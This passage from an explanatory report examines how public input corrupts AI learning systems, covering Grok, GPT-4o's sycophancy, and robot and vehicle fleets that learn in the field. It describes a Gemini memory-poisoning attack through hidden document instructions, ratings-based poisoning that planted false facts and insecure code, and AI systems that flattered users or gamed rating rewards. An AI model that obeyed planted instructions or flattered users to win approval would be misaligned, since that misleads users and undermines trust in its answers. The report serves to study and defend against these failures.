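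The public supplied the posts that Grok matched. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the best-known exchange, which began when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok answered with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI attributed the shutdown to an increase in abusive use. Many users clearly joined in, but neither Musk nor xAI described an organised campaign like 4chan's. Engadget notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

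The strongest evidence that Grok hadn't learned any of this from its users is that the same model behaved normally in other services. If the weights had changed, the trouble should have appeared there too. In a letter to members of Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote that those services were unaffected and that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

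All of this comes from xAI, and its explanation changed. Its first statement, quoted by CBS News, thanked X's users for helping it "update the model where training could be improved", which sounds like a problem with training. xAI had also deliberately made a second change to Grok's instructions within days of the incident, telling it to treat the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, before xAI had explained itself, Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that this change was behind Grok's rightward tilt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's account a flimsy excuse and attributes the controversy to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model.

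Even if the critics are right about Musk's influence, that wouldn't make this a case of poisoned learning. Hansen and xAI both attribute the change to new instructions, which are part of the context. Data already in the model can't explain why its behaviour changed overnight, though training could explain why such material was there for a prompt to bring out. Grok had trained partly on X posts, and in June Musk had asked X's users for "divisive facts" to train it on. The replies included the claim that second-hand smoke isn't real.

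xAI fixed the problem by deleting the instructions. It then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the problem responses to check that Grok no longer responded the same way.

### What an assistant looks up or writes down

A week later, the episode led to a fault in xAI's newer model, Grok 4. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted xAI's explanation. The model had no surname, so when someone asked for it, Grok 4 searched the web, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and based its answer on them. In the model's instructions, xAI told it not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

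The public had changed the answer to that question for everyone who asked, without altering the model's weights and probably without meaning to. Any system that searches the web before answering uses it as a kind of shared memory that anyone can write to.

Outsiders can also plant false information in an assistant's memory. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on Google's Gemini, which can save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. He had Gemini summarise a document containing hidden instructions, which led it to save false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old. Gemini then used them in new conversations. Rehberger did this to his own account, but the document could have come from a stranger. Google rated the risk as low, partly because an attacker would first have to trick the user into opening such a document.

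Unlike the lines in Garvan's bot, a planted note affects only one user, who can delete it, provided they notice it.

### The case where the weights did change

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is the only one of these episodes in which public input demonstrably helped change a model's weights. The input was users' honest ratings, and nobody attacked the model.

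The ratings were one of several suspected causes. According to OpenAI, the update also contained changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.08. With one or two of the changes, the frank answer still scores higher, so an engineer who tests them one at a time will pass each one. With all three, the flattering answer gains 0.24 and scores 0.04 higher than the frank one.

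OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured flattery. The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly looked for harm by malicious users. The trial with a small group of users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured whether people liked answers that the model had just learned to make likeable. A good result in that trial was weak evidence that the answers were good for users.

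OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Restoring the older weights took until about Tuesday, so some users had the flattering model for up to five days. OpenAI has since said it will treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Under that rule, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped this update.

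OpenAI found that a user's stored memory, which is separate from the model's weights, also sometimes made the flattery worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

The company statements and incident reports used for these cases describe no 2026 incident in which public input corrupted a deployed model's weights. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a model's weights have changed, let alone why. OpenAI, for example, explained its training in detail only after the flattery had publicly embarrassed the company.

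### The cases side by side

| Case | Route | Coordination | How long it lasted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot or Not?, 2014 | Probably stored memory, shared by all players | A handful of players, perhaps acting separately | Unknown; until Garvan tested the game | Removed the slurs and discouraged new ones |
| Coca-Cola, 2015 | Fixed rule | One newsroom | Until the campaign ended | Ended the campaign |
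| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Context; the replies themselves predated the launch | Users shared methods | About 20 days | Suspended the service, discarded the database and model |
| Gemini, February 2025 | Stored memory, private to one user | None; one researcher | Until the user deletes the entry | Delete the entry |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | None | Up to five days | Changed the system prompt, then restored older weights |
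| Grok, July 2025 | Context, including the standing instructions | Many users joined in; no known plan | 16 hours | Deleted the instructions |

Of the seven cases, counting Tay, only Bot or Not? fully serves as a warning about systems that learn from the public. Hostile strangers supplied abuse that the system kept and later repeated to someone else. GPT-4o learned from the public without anyone being hostile. Some users of Grok and Luda were hostile, but the available evidence suggests that neither system had learned from them.

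The remedies show the same thing, since most of them would have failed in another case. Removing slurs from a database would not have stopped Grok from matching the tone of a thread, and restoring the launch version would have left Luda unchanged. Better filtering of training data, the usual recommendation after Tay, would not have helped Coca-Cola.

The list is also biased because it includes only failures that people noticed. A chatbot that praises Hitler makes the news within hours, but the one confirmed change to a model's weights produced flattery, which OpenAI's tests missed and many users enjoyed. Such changes may therefore be more common than the public record suggests. OpenAI also did not report in its account how many ratings were behind the update, so it is unclear how many people it would take to produce such a change on purpose.

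## How ratings from a few users can change a model that everyone shares

A few hundred ratings from one hostile user can change which answer a small language model favours on a multiple-choice question, and the change affects everyone who uses that model. Changing the model's replies to open questions is much harder, except when the reply is computer code. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) measured both effects. The researchers, from MIT and IBM, wanted to know whether someone could use ratings to change a model deliberately, as satisfied users had helped do to GPT-4o by accident.

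### From a thumbs-up to a change in the weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and the chatbot picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The user may then rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company stores the prompt, the answer and the rating, pools them with other people's, and later trains the model on the pool. This preference training makes answers that got a thumbs-up more likely and answers that got a thumbs-down less likely.

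Some developers first train a reward model on the ratings. Others train the chat model on them directly, as Hilel and colleagues did with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only one rating per answer. For each rated answer, KTO calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · [r − z₀]), where r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives the same answer. r measures how much more likely training has made the answer, and is zero if the probability hasn't changed. The baseline z₀ is the average of r over all the answers the model in training might give to that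 prompt, so an upvoted answer has to gain more than the model's answers in general. The constant β, which was 0.1 in the study, controls the balance between fitting the ratings and staying close to the frozen copy. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are zero and every answer has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of one answer while z₀ stays close to zero. Then r is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.483 if the answer had a thumbs-up and rises to about 0.517 if it had a thumbs-down. In the thumbs-down case, training will therefore lower the answer's probability.

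The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true or on who rated it. Training adjusts the same weights that produce answers to similar prompts from other people, so one person's rating can affect the answers everyone gets.

### A rating can only reinforce an answer that came up

The attacker in this study is an ordinary user, with no access to the training data or the weights. The attacker chooses the prompt x and the rating f, but the model supplies the answer y. An attacker who wants the model to claim that a "wag" is a jungle animal can type that claim in the prompt, but only the model can put it in the answer. If the model would give that answer once in a million tries, the attacker would have to ask about a million times to get one chance to reward it.

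The attacker therefore needs a prompt that makes the unwanted answer likely, but not certain. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, the unwanted one comes up with probability p. Each upvote moves the model's underlying score for it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. The average change in the score per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and about 25 times smaller when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Downvoting the ordinary answer gives the same result.

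Hilel and colleagues wrote prompts that left the model roughly undecided between a false answer and an ordinary one, and then rewarded the false one. A conference poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues reports that such prompts produced the unwanted answer 68% of the time in Zephyr-7B, the small open model that they went on to train, about 47% in Qwen 2.5 and 43% in GPT-5. GPT-5, a leading commercial model of 2025, was thus just as easy to bring to the starting point. The researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so how it would have changed is unknown.

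Some of what the model learned under this odd prompt carried over to plain questions, and more carried over when the attacker's prompt also contained the question that other people would later ask.

### What the attacker could change

Before testing what ordinary users could do, the researchers measured an upper bound on the effect by writing the poisoned training examples themselves, including the model's answers. They invented two animals, the wag and the drizzle, and trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of which contained false statements about them. The other 90% came from a public set of rated answers, standing in for ordinary users' feedback. The trained model favoured the false statements on 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated them in 93% of its answers to open questions. Ordinary users cannot write the model's answers, so these figures show only how much false information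 this kind of training can instil.

The remaining tests gave the attacker nothing but prompts and ratings.

| Planted content | Who wrote the answers | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | The experimenters | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals | The model | 5% | 51%, or 65% with the later question in the prompt | At most 16% |
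| False financial news | The model | 34% | 86.7% | At most 16% |
| Insecure code | The model | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice figures for the animals again come from 2,000 examples with 10% poisoned, or about 200 hostile ratings. The news items were four false headlines, including one about an emergency rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve. The 86.7% figure comes from the researchers' poster. The untrained model already favoured the false headline a third of the time, which the researchers attributed to its small size.

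They also varied the amount of data, training 240 models for each combination. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the multiple-choice success rate from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same 1,000 raised it from 32% to 73%. Most of the effect remained even though the poisoned share fell from a third to an eleventh, which suggests that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share.

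But that conclusion depends on what the ordinary examples contained. They were about unrelated subjects, and Zephyr-7B had already trained on that dataset, so they did little to counteract the false ratings. In a real product, many people would ask about the Federal Reserve and some would downvote a false answer, but few would ask about a wag. Honest ratings therefore probably protect popular subjects better than this experiment implies, and give obscure ones almost no protection.

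The code test used 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. The planted flaw switched off the check that a program is connected to the website it asked for, so someone in between could read or alter the traffic. The model wrote code with the flaw in 60% of open requests. Code was easier to corrupt than facts, possibly because the flaw is one small choice inside an otherwise normal answer, whereas a false headline has to replace the whole answer.

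Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60% throughout the multiple-choice tests, so a company that checked only such scores before release would have noticed nothing. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, had the same problem when they trained small models on a stream of true and false claims from users. Their main safeguard tested the model on unrelated knowledge and automatically restored the older weights if scores dropped. It discarded true and false claims alike and left the proportion of lies unchanged, because a lie about one fact barely affects the model's answers about others.

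### Favouring a false answer without giving it

The gap between the last two columns of the table comes partly from how Hilel and colleagues scored the tests. On multiple choice, they counted the attack as a success if the model gave the false sentence a higher probability than the true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would produce a particular true sentence once in ten million answers and a false one once in a billion. If training makes the false sentence a thousand times more likely, it becomes more probable than the true one, and the attack counts as a success. Someone who asks an open question would still see the false sentence only once in a million answers.

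For open questions, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each answer repeated the planted claims or showed their influence. Answers about the animals and the news did not change with up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned. The share of affected answers reached 16% only when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, which means about 5,000 hostile ratings. The poster gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the animals and 8% for the news. The finding that a few hundred ratings are enough therefore applies only to multiple-choice questions.

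*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap with a different method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The experimenters poisoned 10% of the pairs by planting a negative view of AI in the answer marked as better. After training, two models gave the planted answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but expressed the negative view in only 30% and 7% of their answers to new prompts about AI. DPO rewards a wider gap in probability between the two answers, and training can widen it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the planted one likely.

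The training method also mattered. In the revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues measured success rates of only 11% and 5% when they used DPO instead of KTO. The conference abstract describes the effects as persisting under both methods, which is a generous reading of those numbers.

### From a small model to a product

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a chat model using the hearts that people can attach to replies from its assistant, Meta AI. They trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict which replies would get one. They then trained the chat model using this prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

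The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It was more cheerful, but it also said goodbye too much, even though nobody had attacked it. Users tend to give hearts, like thumbs-ups, at the end of a chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

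These changes are mostly a matter of tone, but ratings can also change what a model knows, contrary to a common belief that they alter only its style. Hilel and colleagues used ratings to make a model write insecure code, and their upper-bound test planted facts that the model had never seen. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already shown that models trained on simulated user feedback, partly with KTO, can come to behave harmfully towards particular kinds of users, again without an attacker.

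The study can't show whether one person could corrupt a product like Meta's. It used one model with 7 billion parameters, two invented animals, four headlines and one security flaw. In most tests, hostile ratings made up between about a tenth and a half of the data. In a dataset the size of Meta's, 200 hostile ratings would be only 0.02% of the data, and reaching a tenth would take 100,000.

However, only about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies received a heart. Someone who gave one to every reply would therefore supply as many hearts as a thousand typical users who chatted equally often, unless the company limited how much each person could contribute. Han and colleagues also did little filtering, keeping the adversarial examples in the data for the heart model and relying on the safety reward to counteract them. A safety reward might well penalize a dangerous answer, but there is no obvious reason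 it would penalize a false headline.

A separate reward model may offer some protection. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a secret trigger that would make a model obey any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5% of the annotations was enough to corrupt the reward model, but much more poisoning was needed for the trigger to survive the next stage, in which an algorithm called PPO trains the chat model to score well with the reward model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) puts the amount needed at 5% or more, which it calls possibly impractical. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning a single stage of a system with a reward model and PPO failed, but poisoning two stages together worked. With DPO, which has no separate reward model, the effects of poisoning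 the two stages added up.

The 5% figure may not apply to the kind of attack Hilel and colleagues tested, because a trigger that unlocks every harmful request is a more ambitious goal than one false fact or one careless line of code. None of these studies tested its attack on a full production system with a reward model, a safety reward and millions of honest ratings.

### Defences that don't depend on finding the attacker

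One defence limits the damage that any false label can do, without trying to identify which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how far swapping the labels on each pair of answers would shift training. They then drop the pairs with the largest potential effect, or give them less weight. They tested this with 30% of the labels swapped, which they describe as a severe stress test. When the attacker had swapped exactly the most influential pairs, dropping them brought the model closer to a cleanly trained one, cutting the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, dropping pairs did only 9% better than a simpler safeguard that keeps the model close to its starting point.

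The method needs an upper limit on the number of false labels, and it throws away honest data too. Its mathematical guarantee covers only log-linear models, which are much simpler than a chatbot. It also assumes that an attacker swaps labels on existing pairs, but a hostile user creates new examples.

Another approach is to have a separate model check each claim before training. Metales and Grabenheinrich tried two such models, which approved only 4% and 6% of lies about well-known facts. But both checking models also rejected every new true fact that came without a source, so the model being trained learned little from its users beyond what the company could already document.

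### The condition a fleet would have to share

The attacker described by Hilel and colleagues succeeds by influencing both what the model does and how that behaviour is scored. Suppose an outsider makes n attempts, the system shows the unwanted behaviour in a fraction p of them, and the behaviour is scored favourably in a fraction q of those cases. The outsider then gets n · p · q examples that reinforce the behaviour. If either p or q is zero, the outsider gets none, however many attempts they make.

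When users rate the answers, a hostile user can set q to 1. Cursor's coding assistant also meets the condition, since its users give it tasks and their responses become its rewards. A company can remove users' influence on scoring by using fixed checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that such training has no outside preference labels to poison.

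If the company uses its own judge, q is the judge's error rate on the examples an attacker chooses. Metales and Grabenheinrich varied the accuracy of a simulated judge and found that the lies their model learned matched the lies the judge approved almost one for one. An outsider can also influence a judge indirectly. In another test, the system accepted any claim that a trusted source confirmed, and an attacker planted sources for 30% of the lies about known facts. Lies then made up 65 of every 1,000 claims the model learned, compared with 41 when the system relied on the judge alone.

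For a fleet of robots or cars, p is clearly above zero, because anyone on the street can make a vehicle brake, wait or go round them. It is harder to say who determines q. A passenger's rating or a resident's complaint is plainly an outsider's score. A remote operator's correction is not, but an outsider can create the situation that calls for one and may be able to mislead the operator about what is happening. The more these signals determine which manoeuvres training reinforces, the more the fleet shares the chatbot's weakness.

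## How robots and vehicles learn from field experience

Fleets differ in who scores the machines' behaviour. In research systems from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, one robot's attempt at a task can, within minutes, change the policy that all the robots share, but AgiBot describes only operators and testers around the robots. Waymo's cars learn among the public, but Waymo's software scores most of their behaviour, and a safety review comes before each release. Neither company describes a fleet in which strangers score the behaviour and the shared policy changes within hours, which is roughly what people imagine happened to Tay.

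### Sixteen robots that update while they work

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, improved a single policy using the experience of 16 two-armed robots that ran it at the same time. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. It had already trained on about 650 hours of recordings, which included expert demonstrations, earlier attempts and sessions in which a person deliberately explored ways to fail. Four of the robots restocked shelves, freezers and coolers in a mock-up of grocery work. The other twelve worked in groups of three on longer jobs: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. The live run lasted four hours and added about 60 hours of robot experience.

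When a robot finishes an attempt, it uploads the whole record. A central computer mixes new records with old ones, trains the policy on the mixture and broadcasts a new version every 50 training steps. Each robot loads the latest version before its next attempt. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, a finished attempt became available for training after a median of 41 seconds, and a new version reached a robot after a median of 38 seconds. The loop delay can therefore be as short as about 80 seconds plus the training time in between, which the researchers don't report.

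The only reward is a 1 for an attempt that ends in success. Everything else gets 0. Making tea takes three to five minutes, so this single number gives little indication of which movements helped. A second model therefore learns to estimate Q(s, a), the value of making movement a in situation s. Training pushes each estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ^H · V(s′)

Here r is the reward received during the movement, s′ is the situation that follows, and V(s′) is an estimate of how promising that situation is. H is the number of control steps in a movement (30, or one second), and γ, set at 0.9999, slightly discounts later rewards. The formula passes a success label back from the last movement to the first, and would do the same with a mistaken label. A four-minute attempt has 7,200 steps, so a success label at the end is still worth 0.9999^7200, or about 0.49, at the start.

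Wang and colleagues set V to a high percentile of the scores for movements tried in a situation, up to the 90th, rather than to the average, which would hide rare successes. This helps a robot learn from the one good attempt in ten, but it would plausibly also preserve the influence of a bad attempt that someone had marked as good.

The policy then moves towards movements with high scores:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

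π_β is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and λ sets how strongly the scores count against it. As with the chatbots' ratings, nothing in the formula depends on who supplied the score.

New experience also counts for more than its volume suggests. Training drew about equally on old and new recordings. At the end of the four-hour run, 60 hours of new recordings had as much weight as 650 hours of old ones, so each new hour counted about eleven times as much. The imbalance was greater earlier in the run.

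The average score over the eight tasks rose from 76% for a policy trained only on demonstrations to 88% after further training on the old recordings, and to 95% after the live run. The last figure combines success rates with partial-credit scores. On the restocking tasks, each attempt counted as a success or a failure, and the average was about 99%. On the four long jobs, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half marks for a minor imperfection or a single retry, and the average was 91%.

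Wang and colleagues don't say who or what decided during the live run whether an attempt had succeeded. Operators could take over whenever they thought a robot needed correcting, and their corrections went into the training data. The researchers don't describe any test that a new version had to pass before it was broadcast, and they list as a limitation that the method doesn't explicitly model safety. They don't mention members of the public.

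An earlier AgiBot system shows why a company would accept such a short loop. *SOP* (2026) describes ten robots that received new weights every 25 training steps. In one shelf-restocking comparison, 80 extra hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate only from 58% to 61%. Three hours of the robots' own experience, with human corrections, raised it from 57% to 80%. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so they reveal less about where the current policy goes wrong than the robot's own attempts do.

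### Ninety-six robots and no new corrections

Corrections require a skilled person to watch every robot or every few robots, which becomes expensive as a fleet grows. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a method called Collective Experience Learning, which uses expert demonstrations and corrections only to build a starting policy. After that, the robots supply all the movements that the policy learns from, while operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the table and watch for danger.

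The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. Only the phone-packing task used all 96 robots.

Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy trains by imitating them. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the store for the ten successful attempts containing the most similar passage, judged by the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It then makes those passages, plus about a second on either side, more likely to come up in training. After each search, the priority w of a stored movement changes as follows:

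new w = 0.88 · old w + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the movement that lies inside a retrieved passage. A new recording starts with a priority of 0.5. If a movement lies wholly inside a retrieved passage, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, which makes it more than three times as likely to be used as one that the search didn't pick, whose priority falls to 0.44. When the researchers turned this search off in a test with 16 robots, the success rate at packing phones fell from 86.7% to 64.2%.

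A success label adds a robot's movements to the set that the policy copies, while a failure label only changes which movements in that set get more practice. Someone who kept making robots fail at one step would therefore make the fleet practise that step more, using its own successful attempts. To teach the fleet a bad movement, they would need an operator to mark a bad attempt as a success.

The policy ran on cloud servers, which received new weights every 500 training steps during runs of seven to eight hours. If a run used all 10,000 planned steps, the updates came every 20 to 25 minutes. The robots sent camera images to the servers and received movement commands in return, so each update was installed on the servers rather than on 96 robots. In the 16-robot test, the success rate was 75% with updates every 100 steps, 86.7% with updates every 500 and 80% with updates every 1,500. The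 researchers suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

Across the five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The researchers measured this on two robots that had not been used in the training, with 120 attempts per task. In phone packing, the policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, while people operating the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time.

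These tests came after training. The researchers describe no check on a new version before the servers started using it, and some runs needed one because training made the robots worse. Success at packing phones fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with only four robots, and success at plugging in the charger fell from 60% to 40% with two. Nobody had tried to mislead the robots. The researchers suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect a wide enough range of successes to match its failures. All the robots worked at a single site, and the researchers again don't mention the public.

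### Waymo learns on public streets but does its own scoring

Waymo's driving model learns in two loops. In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the model practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, and Waymo generates a better alternative to train on. The public can directly affect only the outer loop, although the simulator also draws on real traffic.

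The Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels. It examines millions of miles of real driving a week, so engineers can spend their time on the most complex cases. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework." But the Critic is only partly separate from the driving model, because both, like the simulator, are adaptations of one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model misinterprets an odd scene, the car may respond badly, and the Critic may miss the error for the same reason.

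Waymo can build several simulations from one recorded event. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that begins with a real encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way, then continues with model-generated camera and lidar images. Engineers can also change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene by typing a description. This makes rare events much more useful, since engineers don't have to wait for one to happen again in the rain. An event that someone had staged could be extended and varied in the same way.

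A change then goes through several steps before it affects a passenger. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and uses them to train smaller "student" models that can. It tests the result in simulation. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. In the car, a separate system checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This check should catch a path that leads into a cyclist, but it is less certain to catch a learned habit of stopping too readily, because an unnecessary stop may not break any rule.

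Waymo's two accounts of the loop omit much of what an outsider would need to judge it, including the time between retrainings, the share of recordings that cars upload, and the number of cars that receive a new version first. They also omit how much a rider's complaint counts and whether the decisions of remote staff become training examples.

Unlike Waymo, some vehicle makers, such as Tesla, sell cars to private owners. A member of the public therefore sits behind the wheel, where a driverless taxi has nobody, and can take over from the driving software.

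### Who can reach each stage

| Stage | AgiBot's research fleets | Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Operators at the site | Anyone on the street |
| Instruction | The researchers | Riders, who choose the destination |
| Human takeover | Operators | Nobody in the car; any use of remote staff's decisions is undisclosed |
| Upload and selection | Software, which sends whole attempts | Mostly the Critic; riders and communities can also flag events |
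| Success label | Operators in one system; undisclosed in the other | Mainly the Critic |
| Training | Company and university researchers | Waymo |
| Release | No check described | Waymo, after simulation and a safety review |

An outsider can most easily affect the scene, which gives the policy a situation but not the right response to it. Waymo's model also predicts what other road users will do, however, and here the public may provide the answer as well. Training usually compares a predictor's forecast with what the person did next, so the model can learn a behaviour without anyone approving of it. If people at a certain crossing often step off the kerb and then step back, a model trained this way will come to expect that, whether they do it out of habit or to tease the cars. In the terms used for chatbot ratings, the behaviour gets a favourable score every time, because the score measures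 only whether the forecast was right.

An instruction has less influence, but it determines what the fleet practises. In the restocking tasks, the robot had to pick the item named in the instruction from a cluttered shelf, and an attempt counted as a success in testing only if the robot picked the right item. The same movement can therefore be correct under one instruction and wrong under another. A rider's choice of destination mainly affects where a car collects data.

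### Taking the controls

A human takeover can have the most direct effect, because the person supplies the movement itself. How much it counts depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues gave corrections no special credit, so an operator's movements earned a reward only if the attempt succeeded. Other methods assume the human is right. For comparison, Collective Experience Learning tested a method called RECAP, which divides movements into good and bad based on an estimate of how much each one helped. Every human movement went into the good group, whatever the estimate.

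They also trained policies directly on operators' corrections, using a method called HG-DAgger. The policy trained on demonstrations assembled the stool 63.3% of the time. After further training on corrections from a single robot, it succeeded only 1.7% of the time on the two test robots, even though the operators were trying to help. With corrections from four robots, it succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers think the single-robot policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

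If a maker of privately driven cars trained on drivers' takeovers in the same way, each driver would in effect be showing the fleet what to copy. A driver who brakes hard at every yellow light would set a bad example without any hostile intent. However, a large fleet has many drivers, and the stool result suggests that even a few independent sources can undo much of the harm from relying on one.

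### What gets uploaded and how much it counts

The robot systems are carefully engineered to get experience data to the training computer. Wang and colleagues' system resends failed uploads and keeps partial files from reaching that computer. Their eight-hour run produced 1,604 attempts, and every attempt received in steady operation reached training. Meta, by contrast, discarded most of its chat logs. The robot systems' safeguards ensure that records are complete, but the events recorded can still be misleading.

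Collective Experience Learning labels every record with the identity of the robot control process that produced it, so that the software doesn't confuse a restarted process with the one that crashed. An engineer could also use these labels to find everything a suspect robot had contributed, although deleting those records wouldn't undo their effect on the weights.

*SOP* is designed so that a new robot can join the fleet by connecting to the system's message queue, and the training computer starts using its data without any reconfiguration. This is convenient in a laboratory, but a company with robots in customers' buildings would need to control which machines can connect, since any machine accepted as a robot could send in training data.

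Outsiders can't alter the training stage directly, but they may be able to affect how much their contribution counts. *SOP* adjusts the share of new data in training, for each task, according to how badly the policy has recently been doing on it:

share of new data = e^(α · L_new) / (e^(α · L_new) + e^(L_old))

L_new and L_old are the policy's average errors on new and old data over the last 200 training steps, and α is a number greater than 1 that favours new data. The system keeps new data's share between 20% and 80%. If the new data differs from what the policy has learned, L_new rises and new data takes a larger share. This is a sensible way to adapt to a changed environment, but it also gives more weight to a run of strange events.

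### Deciding what counts as success

During the 96-robot run, the fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, and an operator had to label each one. The researchers don't report how many operators shared the work or how often their labels were wrong. Some tasks are also easy to mislabel. In the final tests, packing a phone counted as a success only if the manual, cable, charger, case and phone were all in the right places and the box was fully closed, which hides the contents. An operator who only glanced at the closed box during training would have been in much the same position as Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked a model for work they couldn't inspect.

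An outsider at such a site would have to fool an operator to get a false success into the data. On the road, they would have to fool the Critic. Waymo says that feedback from riders and residents helps it pick out events to examine, but doesn't directly determine which manoeuvre the car should have made. A complaint therefore resembles a failure label in Collective Experience Learning, since it points to a problem without providing the solution. This gives a hostile complainant less influence than a hostile user who rates a chatbot's answers, unless Waymo also uses the feedback as a reward. Its accounts are unclear on this.

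### How close any fleet comes to the popular picture of Tay

The most contained systems learn from one robot and change only that robot. The tests of Collective Experience Learning included one such system, RLT. It kept the main policy frozen and trained a small add-on from 30 to 100 attempts by a single robot, with an operator's help. On average, it did 12.3 percentage points worse than the fleet's policy. But if someone misled it, the damage would be limited to that robot unless an engineer copied the add-on to others.

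*SOP*, *Learning while Deploying* and Collective Experience Learning all update a shared policy within hours, and often within minutes. They may fit the popular picture of Tay, a live system that learns continually and shows everyone the result, better than Tay itself did, since there is little evidence that Tay's weights changed during its 16 hours online. Unlike Tay, however, they do not take input from a crowd of public users.

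Many members of the public interact with Waymo's vehicles, but the company retrains centrally and tests each version before release. This probably takes weeks or longer, though Waymo gives no figure. The process seems closer to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o than to the popular account of Tay. An important difference is that OpenAI used the public's ratings as part of the reward.

The closest commercial case to a fast-learning fleet is a factory pilot. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes robots learning on an active production line at the manufacturer Longcheer Technology. In *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, Payne (2025) reports that AgiBot considers the pilot the first use of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics, and that the robots can learn new skills within tens of minutes. But the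 people on a production line are employees, who have supervisors and can be identified. Coco's delivery robots work in public and pass on what they find within minutes, but only through their shared map.

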